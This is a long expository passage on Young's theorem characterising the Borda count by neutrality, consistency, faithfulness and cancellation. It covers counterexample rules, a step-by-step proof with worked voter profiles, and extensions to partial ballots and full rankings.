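If the groups have no winner in common, consistency doesn't restrict who wins when they are combined. For example, if two voters in one group rank A>C>B and a third ranks C>A>B, A wins with 5 points to C's 4 and B's 0. If two voters in a second group rank B>C>A and a third ranks C>B>A, B wins with 5 points to C's 4 and A's 0. Together the groups elect C, with 8 points against 5 each for A and B.

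Faithfulness requires that when there is only one voter, that voter's top alternative is the only winner. If the voter ranks A>B>C, for example, only A wins. The Borda count is faithful because it gives the top alternative m − 1 points and every other alternative fewer.

Cancellation requires all the alternatives to win if every majority margin is zero. On the ballots A>B>C and C>B>A, every pair is tied at one vote each, so A, B and C must all win. Borda satisfies this condition because an alternative's centred score is the sum of its margins, so every score is zero when all the margins are zero.

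### The theorem

Young proved that, for any fixed number of alternatives, the Borda count is the only social choice function that satisfies neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation. A social choice function maps each profile to a set of winners.

None of the conditions mentions points. Borda himself had to assume equal gaps between positions. In Young's theorem the equal gaps are a conclusion.

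Young also did not need to assume anonymity, the equal treatment of voters, because he derived it from consistency and cancellation in the first steps of the proof.

### Zero margins and equal totals

Cancellation applies only to profiles in which every margin is zero, so it does not assume that alternatives with equal Borda totals must tie. It never applies directly with an odd number of voters, because no margin can then be zero. For example, the ballots E>D>C>B>A, C>B>A>E>D and A>D>B>E>C give all five alternatives equal Borda totals, although no margin is zero. The four conditions together imply that all five must win.

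The stronger version sometimes appears in place of Young's. In *ボルダルールの公理化定理に関して*, a Japanese reconstruction of Young's proof, Nagahisa (長久, 2022) explains cancellation in words as requiring a complete tie whenever all Borda scores are equal, but the paper's formal definition is Young's weaker one.

The difference matters because someone can accept the weaker condition without already accepting Borda's way of counting. Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative with the most head-to-head wins, satisfies the weaker condition because when every margin is zero, no alternative has any wins and all of them tie. But suppose eight voters cast these ballots.

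| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | D>A>B>C |
| 1 | D>A>C>B |
| 1 | A>B>C>D |
| 1 | A>C>B>D |
| 1 | B>C>D>A |
| 2 | C>B>D>A |

Each alternative has 12 Borda points. A beats B and C by 5 votes to 3 and loses to D by 6 to 2. B and C each beat only D, and D beats only A. Copeland's rule therefore elects A alone. The rule satisfies Young's cancellation condition but violates the stronger version, which would be enough to exclude it without the other conditions. In Young's theorem, consistency excludes it.

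### Four rules that each fail one condition

A characterisation is more informative if none of its conditions is redundant. Young did not discuss whether any of his conditions are redundant, but Nagahisa shows that none is when there are three or more alternatives, by giving four rules that each violate exactly one condition. The small profiles in the table show the violations.

| Rule | Condition it violates | Ballots | Winners |
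|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, with partial ties broken by a fixed order | Neutrality | A>B>C, B>A>C | A |
| One voter's favourite, but everything if there are more voters | Consistency | A>B>C, A>B>C | A, B, C |
| Lowest Borda total wins | Faithfulness | A>B>C | C |
| Squares of the Borda points | Cancellation | A>B>C, C>B>A | A, C |

The first rule uses a fixed order, here A before B before C. If some but not all alternatives tie for the highest Borda total, only the first of them in this order wins. If all the alternatives tie, they all win, as cancellation requires. On the ballots in the table, A and B have 3 points each, so A wins. A still wins after A and B exchange names, which violates neutrality.

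This rule's consistency is less obvious. If one of two groups has a complete tie, it adds the same number of points to every alternative, so the other group's winners do not change. Otherwise each group elects a single alternative, and consistency applies only if both elect the same one, say x. The Borda winners in the combined electorate are then the alternatives that were Borda winners in both groups. These include x, and since x came first in the fixed order among each group's Borda winners, it also comes first among the combined winners.

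The second rule elects a lone voter's favourite but declares a complete tie in any larger electorate. If two voters both rank A>B>C, the rule elects only A when each votes separately, so consistency requires A to be the only winner when they vote together. Instead, the rule elects B and C as well.

A reversed Borda count, in which the lowest total wins, still meets three of Young's four conditions. Totals still add up across groups, renaming the alternatives still renames the winners in the same way, and all alternatives still have equal totals when every pairwise margin is zero. The reversed count fails the fourth condition, faithfulness, because it gives a lone voter her last choice.

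Squaring the Borda points for three alternatives gives 4, 1 and 0. On the opposite ballots in the table, A and C then have 4 points each and B has 2, so B does not win, although cancellation requires it to. If the points are rescaled so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0, second place is worth 1/4, as it is under the Nauru points for three alternatives. The Nauru scheme therefore also violates only cancellation, as does plurality.

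### When there are only two alternatives

Young's proof uses cycles of at least three alternatives, so Nagahisa proves the case of two alternatives separately and finds that neutrality is unnecessary there. With two alternatives, the Borda count is majority rule, since a first place earns 1 point and a second place earns 0.

The argument adds one voter at a time. For a single voter, faithfulness gives the majority result. If A and B have equally many votes, cancellation makes both win. If A has more votes, the electorate can be split into one voter who prefers A and everyone else. The single voter elects A alone. Among the others, either A and B are tied and both win, or A is still ahead and wins by the result already proved for smaller electorates. In both cases A is the only common winner, so by consistency A alone wins in the full electorate. The same argument applies if B has more votes.

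The non-neutral rule in the table is not a counterexample here, because it breaks only ties that leave out some alternative, and with only two alternatives every tie includes both.

Merlin gives an older characterisation of majority rule, which Kenneth May published in 1952. May's theorem assumes that the rule treats voters alike and treats the two alternatives alike. It also assumes that if an alternative is tied or ahead and a vote changes in its favour, that alternative wins. The theorem keeps the electorate fixed, whereas the argument from Young's conditions relates each electorate to smaller ones.

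### Three rules remain without faithfulness

Faithfulness does surprisingly little of the work. Bubboloni and Gori (2024), in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule*, prove that exactly three rules satisfy neutrality, consistency and cancellation:

- the Borda count;
- the reversed Borda count, which elects the alternatives with the lowest total;
- the rule under which all alternatives always win.

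Their proof covers more than elections because it uses networks, which record a number for each ordered pair of alternatives, such as how often one sports team beat another. Consistency then means that if some teams win both of two separate competitions, exactly those teams win when all the matches are counted together. A profile of ballots also produces a network, in which the number for each pair x and y is how many voters prefer x to y.

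The three conditions are very restrictive. In the 21-voter profile from the beginning, B has the highest Borda total and A the lowest, so a rule that satisfies the conditions must elect B alone, A alone or all three alternatives.

One election of this kind is also enough to identify the rule, because the three rules give different sets of winners whenever the Borda totals are not all equal. So if a rule meets the three conditions and elects only B from the 21 ballots, it must agree with the Borda count on every other profile. Bubboloni and Gori can therefore replace faithfulness with the weaker requirement that the rule agree with Borda on at least one profile with unequal totals.

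The reversed rule satisfies the other three conditions because they do not distinguish the top of a ballot from the bottom. If a rule satisfies them, so does the rule obtained by first reversing every ballot. Faithfulness establishes that voters list their favourites first. It also excludes the rule that elects every alternative, because it requires a single winner when there is only one voter.

### From scoring rules in general to Borda

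Two results from the same years are more general than Young's theorem. In 1973 John Smith proved that every neutral and separable procedure is a generalised point system, where "separable" is his term for consistent. Young gave a proof for rules that produce a collective ranking, which Merlin considers shorter and clearer, and in 1975 he published the corresponding theorem for rules that choose a set of winners. It shows that the rules that treat all voters alike, treat all alternatives alike and satisfy consistency are exactly the scoring rules, counting those that use further sets of points to break ties.

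Merlin illustrates these generalised rules with one that counts first places and uses second places only to break ties. Suppose 1,000 voters rank A>B>C and 999 rank B>C>A. A wins because it has one more first place. If another voter casts B>C>A, A and B have 1,000 first places each, but B wins because it has 1,000 second places and A has none. The same happens with a million voters on each side. A is therefore the only winner however small its lead is as a share of the vote, but it loses outright when the shares are equal.

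Continuity, which Smith calls the Archimedean condition, excludes such jumps. If A is at least level with B in every profile of a sequence, it must also be at least level with B in the profile that the sequence's vote shares approach. With this condition, a single set of points determines the result. The points are guaranteed to fall from the top of the ballot to the bottom only under a further condition, such as monotonicity, which means that moving an alternative up on a ballot cannot harm it.

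Of these scoring rules, only those with equal gaps satisfy cancellation. If two voters rank x and y next to each other but in opposite orders, swapping x and y on both ballots leaves every margin unchanged. The swap leaves x's lead in points unchanged only if the gap between x and y is the same on both ballots.

Adding the reverse of each original ballot makes all the margins zero. Cancellation then requires x and y to tie both before and after the exchange, so the gaps must be equal wherever x and y are ranked.

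Equal gaps between points can be positive, zero or negative, which gives the three rules that Bubboloni and Gori found. Faithfulness requires the gaps to be positive. Continuity is unnecessary because any additional points used to break ties would also have to satisfy cancellation. Their gaps would then be equal too, so the additional points could not separate alternatives that tied under the Borda count.

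Young's 1974 theorem thus follows from his general theorem for sets of winners, but he proved it directly a year before he published the general one.

### What the theorem can justify

Young's theorem gives anyone who accepts all four conditions a conclusive reason to use the Borda count, so someone who rejects the count must dispute at least one of them. A defender of plurality has to reject cancellation, because plurality satisfies the other three. With the ballots A>B>C and C>B>A, that defender must argue that B should lose because neither voter ranks it first.

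Anyone who wants a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has to reject consistency instead. *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) cites a 1978 theorem by Young and Arthur Levenglick that no voting rule can both satisfy consistency and always elect the Condorcet winner. For rules that treat all voters and all alternatives alike, nine voters are enough to show the conflict.

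| Group | Ballots | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six voters | 2 each of A>B>C, B>C>A, C>A>B | 4–2 | 2–4 | 4–2 |
| Last three voters | 2 B>A>C, 1 A>B>C | 1–2 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| All nine | | 5–4 | 5–4 | 7–2 |

The first six ballots form two balanced cycles, so all three alternatives must tie for the win. Among the last three voters, B is the Condorcet winner. If the rule elects B from those three ballots, consistency requires B to win alone among all nine voters, since B is the only winner the two groups share. But A is the Condorcet winner among all nine. The Borda count satisfies consistency and elects B with 11 points, ahead of A with 10 and C with 6.

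This example also connects the theorem with the dispute between Saari and Risse. Consistency implies that a group which elects every alternative can join or leave an electorate without changing the winners. So once a balanced cycle counts as a complete tie, it has no influence on the rest of the election, as Saari assumes and Risse denies. Young's theorem does not refute Risse, because it assumes consistency.

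A short list of attractive conditions does not by itself make a rule better than its rivals. Merlin mentions a survey by Chebotarev and Shamis that lists more than forty characterisations of scoring rules. One characterisation that Merlin presents, due to Richelson and Ching, singles out plurality. It combines equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of alternatives and consistency with a "reduction" condition, under which removing an alternative must not change the result if every voter prefers the same other alternative to it.

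The Borda count violates this condition, which sounds as natural as cancellation. In the earlier example with three ballots A>B>C and two B>C>A, every voter prefers B to C, yet removing C changes the Borda winner from B to A. Borda and plurality both satisfy consistency, so someone undecided between cancellation and reduction cannot use Young's theorem to choose between the two rules.

The conditions also concern how a rule behaves across electorates. For a committee that always has seven voting members, faithfulness and cancellation never apply directly, because faithfulness concerns a single voter and cancellation requires an even number of voters. Consistency compares the committee with smaller groups that never vote separately, or with larger ones that never meet. The committee can still value a rule that would treat all these groups coherently, but it needs a reason to care about elections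 it will never hold. An association whose branches vote separately and then combine their ballots has a clearer reason, since its members may well object if an alternative that wins in every branch loses overall.

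## Why do the four conditions leave only the Borda count?

On some profiles, Young's conditions determine the winner in a few steps. Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, give the example of two voters who rank A>B>C and a third who ranks C>B>A. By faithfulness, one of the A>B>C voters, taken alone, elects only A. The other two voters have opposite rankings, so by cancellation they elect all three alternatives. Only A wins in both groups, so by consistency A alone wins when the groups are combined.

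Most profiles do not split this way, so the proof of Young's theorem replaces each of them with another that has the same majority margins and does split into groups whose winners follow from the conditions. The version below is for three or more alternatives. Throughout, f is any social choice function that satisfies neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation, and X is the set of all alternatives. The proof shows that f always elects the Borda winners.

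### Profiles with equal margins have the same winners

Suppose that the profiles P and Q have the same majority margins and no voters in common. Bring in a group R of new voters who cast the reverse of every ballot in Q. R cancels Q, and because P has the same margins as Q, R also cancels P. Now let all three groups vote together. R and Q jointly elect everything, so by consistency adding them to P leaves P's winners unchanged. But P and R also jointly elect everything, so adding them to Q leaves Q's winners unchanged. The combined electorate is the same in both cases, so P and Q must have the same winners. In symbols,

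f(P) = f(P) ∩ f(R + Q) = f(P + R + Q) = f(P + R) ∩ f(Q) = f(Q),

because f(R + Q) and f(P + R) both equal X.

If P and Q share voters, let new voters copy the ballots of P. This copy has the same margins as P and Q and shares no voters with either, so it has the same winners as both.

P and Q need not be the same size. Anonymity also follows, because exchanging ballots between voters doesn't change the margins. Nagahisa proves anonymity first and then adds opposing voters to the smaller profile until the sizes match, but the three-group argument makes both steps unnecessary. In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981) use a similarly short argument for rules that produce a ranking, in which they add the reverse of one profile to the other.

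### From ballots to tables of margins

Since only the margins matter, we can work with tables of margins instead of ballots. A table U gives a number U(x, y) for every two alternatives x and y, with U(y, x) = −U(x, y). We can subtract tables or divide them by three, which is impossible with voters.

Every table of whole numbers or fractions has a multiple that comes from a profile, though the table itself may not. On strict ballots, for example, the margins are either all odd or all even. To construct the multiple, start with two voters. One ranks x first and y second, followed by the other alternatives in some order. The other ranks those other alternatives first, in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Then x beats y by 2 and every other pair is tied, as A beats B with the ballots A>B>C>D and D>C>A>B. We can combine such pairs of voters to produce any table of even whole numbers,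 and multiplying a table of fractions by twice a common denominator gives a table of this kind.

We can therefore extend f to a rule F on tables:

F(U) = f(P), where P is any profile whose margins are k × U for some positive whole number k.

The choice of P does not affect the winners. If P has the margins kU and Q has the margins lU, then l copies of P and k copies of Q both have the margins klU, so these two profiles have the same winners. Copying a profile does not change its winners, because consistency gives f(P + P′) = f(P) ∩ f(P′) = f(P) when P′ is a copy of P.

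The conditions carry over to F. Renaming the alternatives in a table renames its winners, multiplying a table by a positive number leaves its winners unchanged, and F maps the table of zeros to X. If F(U) and F(V) overlap, then F(U + V) = F(U) ∩ F(V). This follows by taking P with the margins kU and Q with the margins lV, and combining l copies of P with k copies of Q.

### Cycles have no effect on the winners

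A table is purely cyclic if each alternative's margins add up to zero, which means all the Borda totals are equal. Cancellation covers only the table of zeros, so we still have to prove that every alternative wins under the other purely cyclic tables.

Start with a complete cycle, one that runs through all m alternatives. In this table, which we can call Z, a1 beats a2 by 1, a2 beats a3 by 1, and so on until am beats a1 by 1, and all other pairs are tied. If we rename each alternative as the next one in the cycle, the table stays the same, so the set of winners must stay the same. But by neutrality the renaming also moves each winner one place along. If a1 wins, a2 must win, then a3, and so on around the cycle. Writing σ for the renaming,

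F(Z) = F(σ(Z)) = σ(F(Z)), so F(Z) = X.

This argument needs at least three alternatives. With only two, A would have to beat B while B beat A.

Shorter cycles reduce to complete ones. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1, while a fourth alternative D ties with all of them. Insert D into each of the three gaps in turn:

- A beats D, D beats B, B beats C, C beats A;
- A beats B, B beats D, D beats C, C beats A;
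- A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats A.

In the sum of these three tables, D has one win and one loss against each of the others, so its margins are zero. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2, so the original cycle is half the sum of three complete cycles. In general, inserting a new alternative into each gap of a cycle of length k produces k cycles of length k + 1. Each original link is missing from one of them, so their sum is k − 1 times the original cycle. Repeating this produces cycles that contain all m alternatives. Bubboloni and Gori write out the identity in full and credit Young with the idea.

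Finally, every purely cyclic table is a sum of cycles. Unless the table is all zeros, it contains a majority cycle, because every alternative that loses to one rival must beat another. Subtracting this cycle, multiplied by the smallest margin along it, reduces at least one margin to zero, reverses none, and keeps the table purely cyclic. The number of non-zero margins falls each time, so repeating the procedure eventually leaves only zeros.

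Every purely cyclic table V is therefore a sum of positive multiples of complete cycles. Each of these elects X, so by repeated use of consistency F(V) = X. Now suppose that two tables U and U′ give every alternative the same centred Borda score. Their difference V = U − U′ is purely cyclic, so

F(U) = F(U′ + V) = F(U′) ∩ X = F(U′).

The winners thus depend only on the Borda scores. We do not yet know whether high scores help an alternative to win.

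### One alternative against the rest

Faithfulness ensures that the rule favours alternatives ranked higher rather than lower. Choose an alternative x and take (m − 1)! voters, one for each possible ballot that ranks x first. By faithfulness, each voter alone would elect only x, so by consistency they elect only x together. On these ballots x beats every other alternative by (m − 1)! votes, and any two of the others are tied, since each is ranked above the other equally often.

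Let K(x) be the table in which x beats every other alternative by 1 and all other pairs are tied. The margins on these ballots are (m − 1)! times K(x), so

F(K(x)) = {x}.

Two ballots would be enough, as in Nagahisa's version: both rank x first, and they rank the other alternatives in opposite orders.

### A group against the rest

Now take a group G that contains some but not all of the alternatives. Let K(G) be the table in which every member of G beats every outsider by 1 and all other pairs are tied. We want to show that F(K(G)) = G.

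If we swap names among the members of G, the table does not change, so by neutrality either all of them win or none does. The same is true of the outsiders. We still have to show that no outsider can win.

Suppose that an outsider y wins. By neutrality, y then also wins under K(H) for every other group H of the same size that leaves y out. Add up the tables K(H) for all the groups of this size without y, including G. Since y wins under each table, consistency implies that y wins under the sum. In that sum the other alternatives all have the same position, so they tie with each other, and each beats y by the same amount. The sum is therefore a positive multiple of −K(y), the table in which y loses to everything by 1. If the groups have k members,

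sum of all K(H) = −c × K(y),

where c is the number of these groups that contain a given alternative other than y.

So y wins under −K(y). Since y is also the only winner under K(y), it is the only winner under K(y) + (−K(y)) by consistency. But this sum is the table of zeros, under which every alternative in X wins by cancellation. This contradiction means that no outsider wins. Some alternative must win, so at least one member of G does, and therefore all of them do.

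Four ballots over three alternatives illustrate the argument. Suppose B>C>A and C>B>A elected A, perhaps along with others. The ballots A>B>C and A>C>B elect A alone, so by consistency A would be the only winner on all four. But every pair is tied on the four ballots, so all three alternatives must win.

Bubboloni and Gori prove the same result by induction. They start with the group of all alternatives, whose table contains only zeros, and remove one member at a time.

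### Building the Borda result in layers

Now take any table U and number the alternatives x1, x2, ..., xm by centred Borda score, from the highest s1 to the lowest sm. Let G1 contain only x1, G2 contain x1 and x2, and so on. Leaving out any purely cyclic part, which does not affect the winners, we can write the table as

(s1 − s2)/m × K(G1) + (s2 − s3)/m × K(G2) + ... + (s(m−1) − sm)/m × K(G(m−1)).

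We can check this by comparing xi with an alternative xj further down the list. Only the groups from Gi to G(j−1) contain xi but not xj. Their coefficients add up to (si − sj)/m, which is the part of the margin that comes from the difference in scores.

The alternatives are in order of score, so no coefficient is negative. A coefficient is zero when two neighbouring scores are equal, and we can drop that term. The winners for each remaining table K(Gi) are the members of Gi. These groups are nested and all contain x1, so by consistency the winners for the sum are the alternatives that belong to every group. Those alternatives form the smallest remaining group, which ends at the first drop in the scores and so contains exactly the alternatives with the highest score.

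For example, if x1 and x2 tie for the highest score and x3 has a lower one, the term for G1 disappears and the smallest remaining group is G2, so x1 and x2 both win. If all the scores are equal, no terms remain and all the alternatives win. In every case f elects the Borda winners, which completes the proof.

### The proof applied to 21 voters

In the 21-voter profile, the centred scores are 14 for B, −4 for C and −10 for A. The coefficients are therefore (14 + 4)/3 = 6 for the group {B} and (−4 + 10)/3 = 2 for {B, C}. The cyclic part adds 3 to each of the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A.

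Seventeen voters are enough to reproduce these margins. In the table, a negative margin of A over B means that B is ahead.

| Ballots | A over B | B over C | C over A | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 B>A>C, 3 B>C>A | −6 | +6 | 0 | B |
| 1 B>C>A, 1 C>B>A | −2 | 0 | +2 | B, C |
| 3 each of A>B>C, B>C>A, C>A>B | +3 | +3 | +3 | A, B, C |
| All 17 | −5 | +9 | +5 | B |

The six voters in the first row all rank B first, so faithfulness and consistency make B the only winner. In the second row, the argument about outsiders excludes A, and neutrality requires B and C to win or lose together, so both win. The nine voters in the third row form three balanced cycles, so every alternative wins. B is the only alternative that wins in every row.

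The 21 original voters have the same margins as these 17, so they must also elect B. To prove this, we combine the 21 and the 17 with another 17 voters who reverse the ballots of the first 17, making 55 voters. The conclusion about 21 voters therefore depends on how the rule would treat all 55. Nagahisa notes that the proof relies heavily on the freedom to choose any finite group of voters, and regrets that this makes the theorem hard to compare with Arrow's.

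With more alternatives, one may first have to copy the original profile. Cailloux and Endriss work through the case of two voters who rank A>B>D>C and C>B>A>D. The Borda totals are 4 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. Four copies of this profile have the same margins as 14 voters in the following groups:

- A>B>C>D and B>A>D>C, which elect A and B;
- two copies each of A>B>C>D and C>B>A>D, which elect A, B and C;
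- the four rotations of A>D>C>B and the four rotations of A>B>D>C, which elect everything.

A and B are the only winners common to all the groups, so they win among the 14 voters, among the four copies and in the original profile. Cailloux and Endriss turned this method into an algorithm that can justify the Borda result for any profile. It is meant for people who may not follow a general proof but can judge whether the result of each small election is reasonable. To keep the justifications short, the algorithm assumes the winners of the small groups instead of deriving them from Young's conditions.

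### What goes wrong without each condition

A rule that violates cancellation can choose different winners for profiles with the same margins. Plurality elects A in the 21-voter profile but B in the 17-voter profile with the same margins, where B has 10 first places, C has 4 and A has 3.

Without consistency, adding balanced cycles can change the result, even though the rule elects every alternative from those cycles alone. Copeland's rule elects B from the 21 voters, but if we add 18 voters who form six balanced cycles, the majorities form a cycle and the rule elects all three alternatives. Consistency would require B to remain the only winner.

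The arguments about cycles and groups both depend on neutrality. A variant of the Borda count could add up each alternative's margins but give the contest between A and B 10 per cent more weight. This rule satisfies consistency and cancellation, and with three alternatives it is faithful, since a lone voter's favourite scores at least 2 and every other alternative at most 0.1. But on the ballots A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, A scores 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, B scores 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 and C scores 0, so A wins alone.

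A Borda count that breaks partial ties alphabetically is compatible with the argument about cycles, because it leaves complete ties unbroken. But it conflicts with the argument about groups, because it elects only B from the ballots B>C>A and C>B>A.

The proof first needs faithfulness at K(x), the table in which x beats every other alternative by 1. Without faithfulness, neutrality requires the alternatives other than x to win or lose together, so the winners can be x alone, all the others, or all the alternatives including x. Each possibility leads to one of the three rules that Bubboloni and Gori found.

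### Young's original argument and later versions

Young's original proof follows the same plan but uses a theorem from graph theory to show that complete cycles generate all purely cyclic tables. It treats each table as a vector with one entry for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of alternatives. Setting all the Borda scores to zero imposes m − 1 independent equations, since the scores always add up to zero. The purely cyclic tables therefore form a space of dimension

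m(m − 1)/2 − (m − 1) = (m − 1)(m − 2)/2.

Young cites the graph theorist Frank Harary for the fact that complete cycles span a space of this dimension. Zwicker also cites Harary, for the split into a cyclic part and score differences.

Nagahisa found that Young's proof was hard for readers because the connection between ballots, vectors and graphs was unclear and few economists knew the theorem about cycles. The reconstruction therefore explains how to get from ballots to vectors and replaces the theorem with a geometric argument. In a complete cycle, x wins once and loses once, so multiplying the cycle's entries by the corresponding entries of K(x) and adding the products gives 1 − 1 = 0. This means that the two tables are perpendicular. Nagahisa concludes that the complete cycles generate every table perpendicular to all the tables K(x), and these perpendicular tables are exactly the purely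 cyclic ones.

This argument proves that complete cycles are purely cyclic, but not that they generate all purely cyclic tables. With four alternatives, for example, a single complete cycle is perpendicular to every K(x), but its multiples form only a one-dimensional subspace of the three-dimensional space of purely cyclic tables. The proof above fills this gap without graph theory by inserting new alternatives into shorter cycles.

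Cailloux and Endriss close it differently, by listing (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 complete cycles and proving that none is a combination of the others. Ten alternatives have 9! = 362,880 complete cycles, but 36 are enough, which keeps their algorithm practical.

In *A proof technique for social choice with variable electorate*, Hansson and Sahlquist (1976) characterised the Borda count by a different technique from Young's. Nagahisa describes their proof as one without linear algebra. Bubboloni and Gori say that attempts to avoid linear algebra and graph theory led to weaker results. They kept both tools, which allowed them to extend the theorem from elections to networks.

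Nitzan and Rubinstein simplified the problem by changing the ballots. Their voters compare every pair of alternatives, and a voter may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also replaced faithfulness with a monotonicity condition. If A ranks at least as high as B in the collective ranking and one voter changes her mind in favour of A against some third alternative, A must then rank strictly above B.

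With such ballots, one can redistribute the voters' comparisons without changing any head-to-head result. In the 21-voter profile, C is ahead of B only on the six ballots C>B>A. If these six voters swap their opinions about A and C with six of the eight who rank A>B>C, all twelve have cyclic preferences in which each alternative wins once. Nitzan and Rubinstein prove that the rule must rank the alternatives on a single voter's ballot by their number of wins, so B and C tie on these twelve ballots. B is ahead of C on the other nine, so consistency puts B ahead overall. Nitzan and Rubinstein's proof does not need to break tables down into cycles, but it does not prove Young's theorem, because it requires the rule to accept ballots that are not rankings.

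In *A Simple Characterization of Approval Voting*, Alós-Ferrer (2006) simplified the proof of a related theorem by Peter Fishburn. In approval voting, each voter approves any number of alternatives, and those with the most approvals win. Alós-Ferrer showed that faithfulness, consistency and cancellation are enough to characterise it, so Fishburn's assumption of neutrality was unnecessary.

The proof for the Borda count helps explain the difference. A voter who approves only the group G contributes exactly the margins in K(G). Sums of such tables have no cyclic part, so no argument about cycles is needed. Faithfulness for approval ballots also directly requires that G be elected when that voter is the only one. The two arguments that use neutrality for the Borda count are therefore unnecessary.

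## Does the result survive other ballots and other conditions?

Young's theorem assumes that every voter ranks all the alternatives without ties. Real voters often rank only a few alternatives or see no difference between some of them, so anyone who runs a Borda count has to decide how many points a tied or unranked alternative earns.

### Points for tied and unranked alternatives

Suppose a voter with four alternatives ranks A first and B second and leaves C and D blank. The usual interpretation is that she ranks C and D as tied below B. There are at least four ways to score her ballot.

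- Number below minus number above: A has three alternatives below it and none above, so it scores 3. B scores 2 − 1 = 1, and C and D score 0 − 2 = −2 each.
- Averaged points: C and D share third and fourth place, which are worth 1 and 0 points, so each gets 1/2.
- Zero for the unranked: A and B get their usual 3 and 2 points, and C and D get nothing.
- Borda's own formula, as Peter Emerson of the de Borda Institute in Belfast reads it in *The original Borda count and partial voting* (2013): Borda gave last place 1 point and added one for each step up. Emerson takes "last" to mean the last preference that the voter actually casts, so B gets 1 point, A gets 2, and C and D get nothing.

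| Method | A | B | C | D | B's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below minus above | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| Averaged points | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 1/2 |
| Zero for the unranked | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Borda's formula | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaged points always give the same result as below minus above, because each alternative's below-minus-above score is twice its averaged points minus (m − 1). This also holds for ties higher up the ballot. If a voter puts A first, B and C together in second place and D last, the averaged points are 3, 1 1/2, 1 1/2 and 0, and the below-minus-above scores are 3, 0, 0 and −3.

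Borda's formula also has an equivalent form. Adding 1 to every score on the ballot turns 2, 1, 0, 0 into 3, 2, 1, 1, so C and D each get the points for third place. In *The Borda class*, Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021) use "optimistic" for this version and "pessimistic" for the one that gives unranked alternatives zero points.

The way incomplete ballots are scored affects how people vote. A full ballot A>B>C>D puts A ahead of B, C and D by 1, 2 and 3 points. If the voter names only A and the unranked candidates get zero, A leads each of them by 3 points. Leaving out the rivals therefore helps A against B and C and makes no difference against D. If everyone does this, the count becomes plurality, which Borda wanted to replace. With averaged points, naming only A puts it 2 points ahead of each rival, which helps A against B but hurts it against D. Under Borda's formula the lead is only 1 point,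 so a voter never helps her favourite by leaving names out.

Emerson takes this as a sign that Borda chose his formula more shrewdly than later writers realised. But the formula disadvantages voters who honestly see no difference between B, C and D, because they can give A only a third of the lead that a full ballot gives it over the last-placed alternative.

### What cancellation requires

Young's cancellation condition supports averaging. Suppose that, with three alternatives, two voters name only A, one ranks B>C>A and one ranks C>B>A. A ties with B and with C by 2 votes to 2, and B ties with C by 1 to 1, so cancellation requires a complete tie. If each unranked alternative gets s points, A has 4 points and B and C have 3 + 2s each. The three scores are equal only if s = 1/2, the average of 1 and 0. A wins if unranked alternatives get zero, while B and C tie for first under Borda's formula,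 which amounts to s = 1.

Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that when ballots rank only the top alternatives, averaged Borda is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, consistency, cancellation and a monotonicity condition. The monotonicity condition, which replaces faithfulness, requires that if *b* is among the winners and a voter who ranked *a* above *b* swaps the two, *b* becomes the only winner.

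They also characterise a wider class of rules, which give the ranked alternatives m − 1, m − 2 and so on points, and give every unranked alternative the same lower number, which may depend on how many are unranked. To do this, they weaken cancellation so that it applies only within a set of alternatives that every voter ranks above all the others. Equal treatment of voters follows from the other conditions in Young's theorem, but not with this weaker form of cancellation. For example, the optimistic version would still meet the other conditions if it counted one particular voter's ballot twice whenever she ranked only one alternative.

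Another advantage of averaging is that an alternative's score is still the sum of its majority margins, so a Condorcet loser still cannot win. If unranked alternatives get zero points, a Condorcet loser can win, as an example from the same paper shows. Four of nine voters name only A. Of the other five, two rank B>C>D>A, one ranks C>D>B>A, one D>B>C>A and one D>C>B>A. A loses to every rival by 5 votes to 4 but wins with 12 points against 10 for each of the others. Averaging gives B, C and D one more point from each of the four short ballots, so they finish with 14 each.

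Borda's formula avoids the mistake on these ballots but can make it on others. Suppose two voters rank A>B>C, two rank A>C>B, five name only B and five name only C. A gets 4 × 3 = 12 points, and B and C get 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 each. A wins, although B and C are each above A on five ballots and below it on only four. The formula gives full ballots more weight than short ones, which discourages voters from leaving names out.

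Young stated without proof that his four conditions also single out the below-minus-above score when voters may tie alternatives anywhere on the ballot. Bubboloni and Gori prove this and show that the same conditions lead to approval voting when voters can only say yes or no to each alternative. If a voter approves k of the m alternatives, each approved one has m − k below it and scores m − k, while each of the others has k above it and scores −k. An approved alternative therefore scores m more than an unapproved one, however many the voter approves, so the alternative with the most approvals has the highest total.

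If each voter may name only one alternative, the conditions lead to plurality. The earlier finding that plurality violates cancellation still holds, because it concerned full rankings. If two voters rank the alternatives A>B>C and C>B>A, B ties with both A and C. If one instead votes only for A and the other only for C, B loses to each by one vote to none. A defender of plurality can therefore accept all four conditions, but must then explain why voters should not be asked for more than one name.

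### From winners to whole rankings

Young's theorem concerns only the winners, so it leaves open how to order the other alternatives. In the earlier example with two ballots A>B>C, two B>C>A and one C>A>B, the Borda totals give the order B, A, C. If we instead elect B, remove it and recount the ballots for the other two, C beats A by 3 votes to 2, so the order is B, C, A. Both methods give the same winners on every profile.

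Nitzan and Rubinstein's 1981 theorem covers the whole ranking. It uses the consistency condition for pairs of alternatives described earlier: if two alternatives tie in one group of voters and one of them leads in another, that one stays ahead when the groups are combined. Ranking alternatives by their Borda totals is the only method that satisfies this condition together with neutrality, cancellation and Nitzan and Rubinstein's version of monotonicity.

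The theorem also covers voters with cyclic preferences. An alternative's score is the number of comparisons it wins minus the number it loses, so a voter whose preferences cycle among three alternatives has the same effect as one who is indifferent among them.

### Two conditions for a fixed electorate

Young's theorem relies on comparing different electorates, so Barberà and Bossert's is more relevant to a committee whose membership never changes. It characterises the Borda ranking for any fixed number of voters, using two conditions on how to rank a pair x and y.

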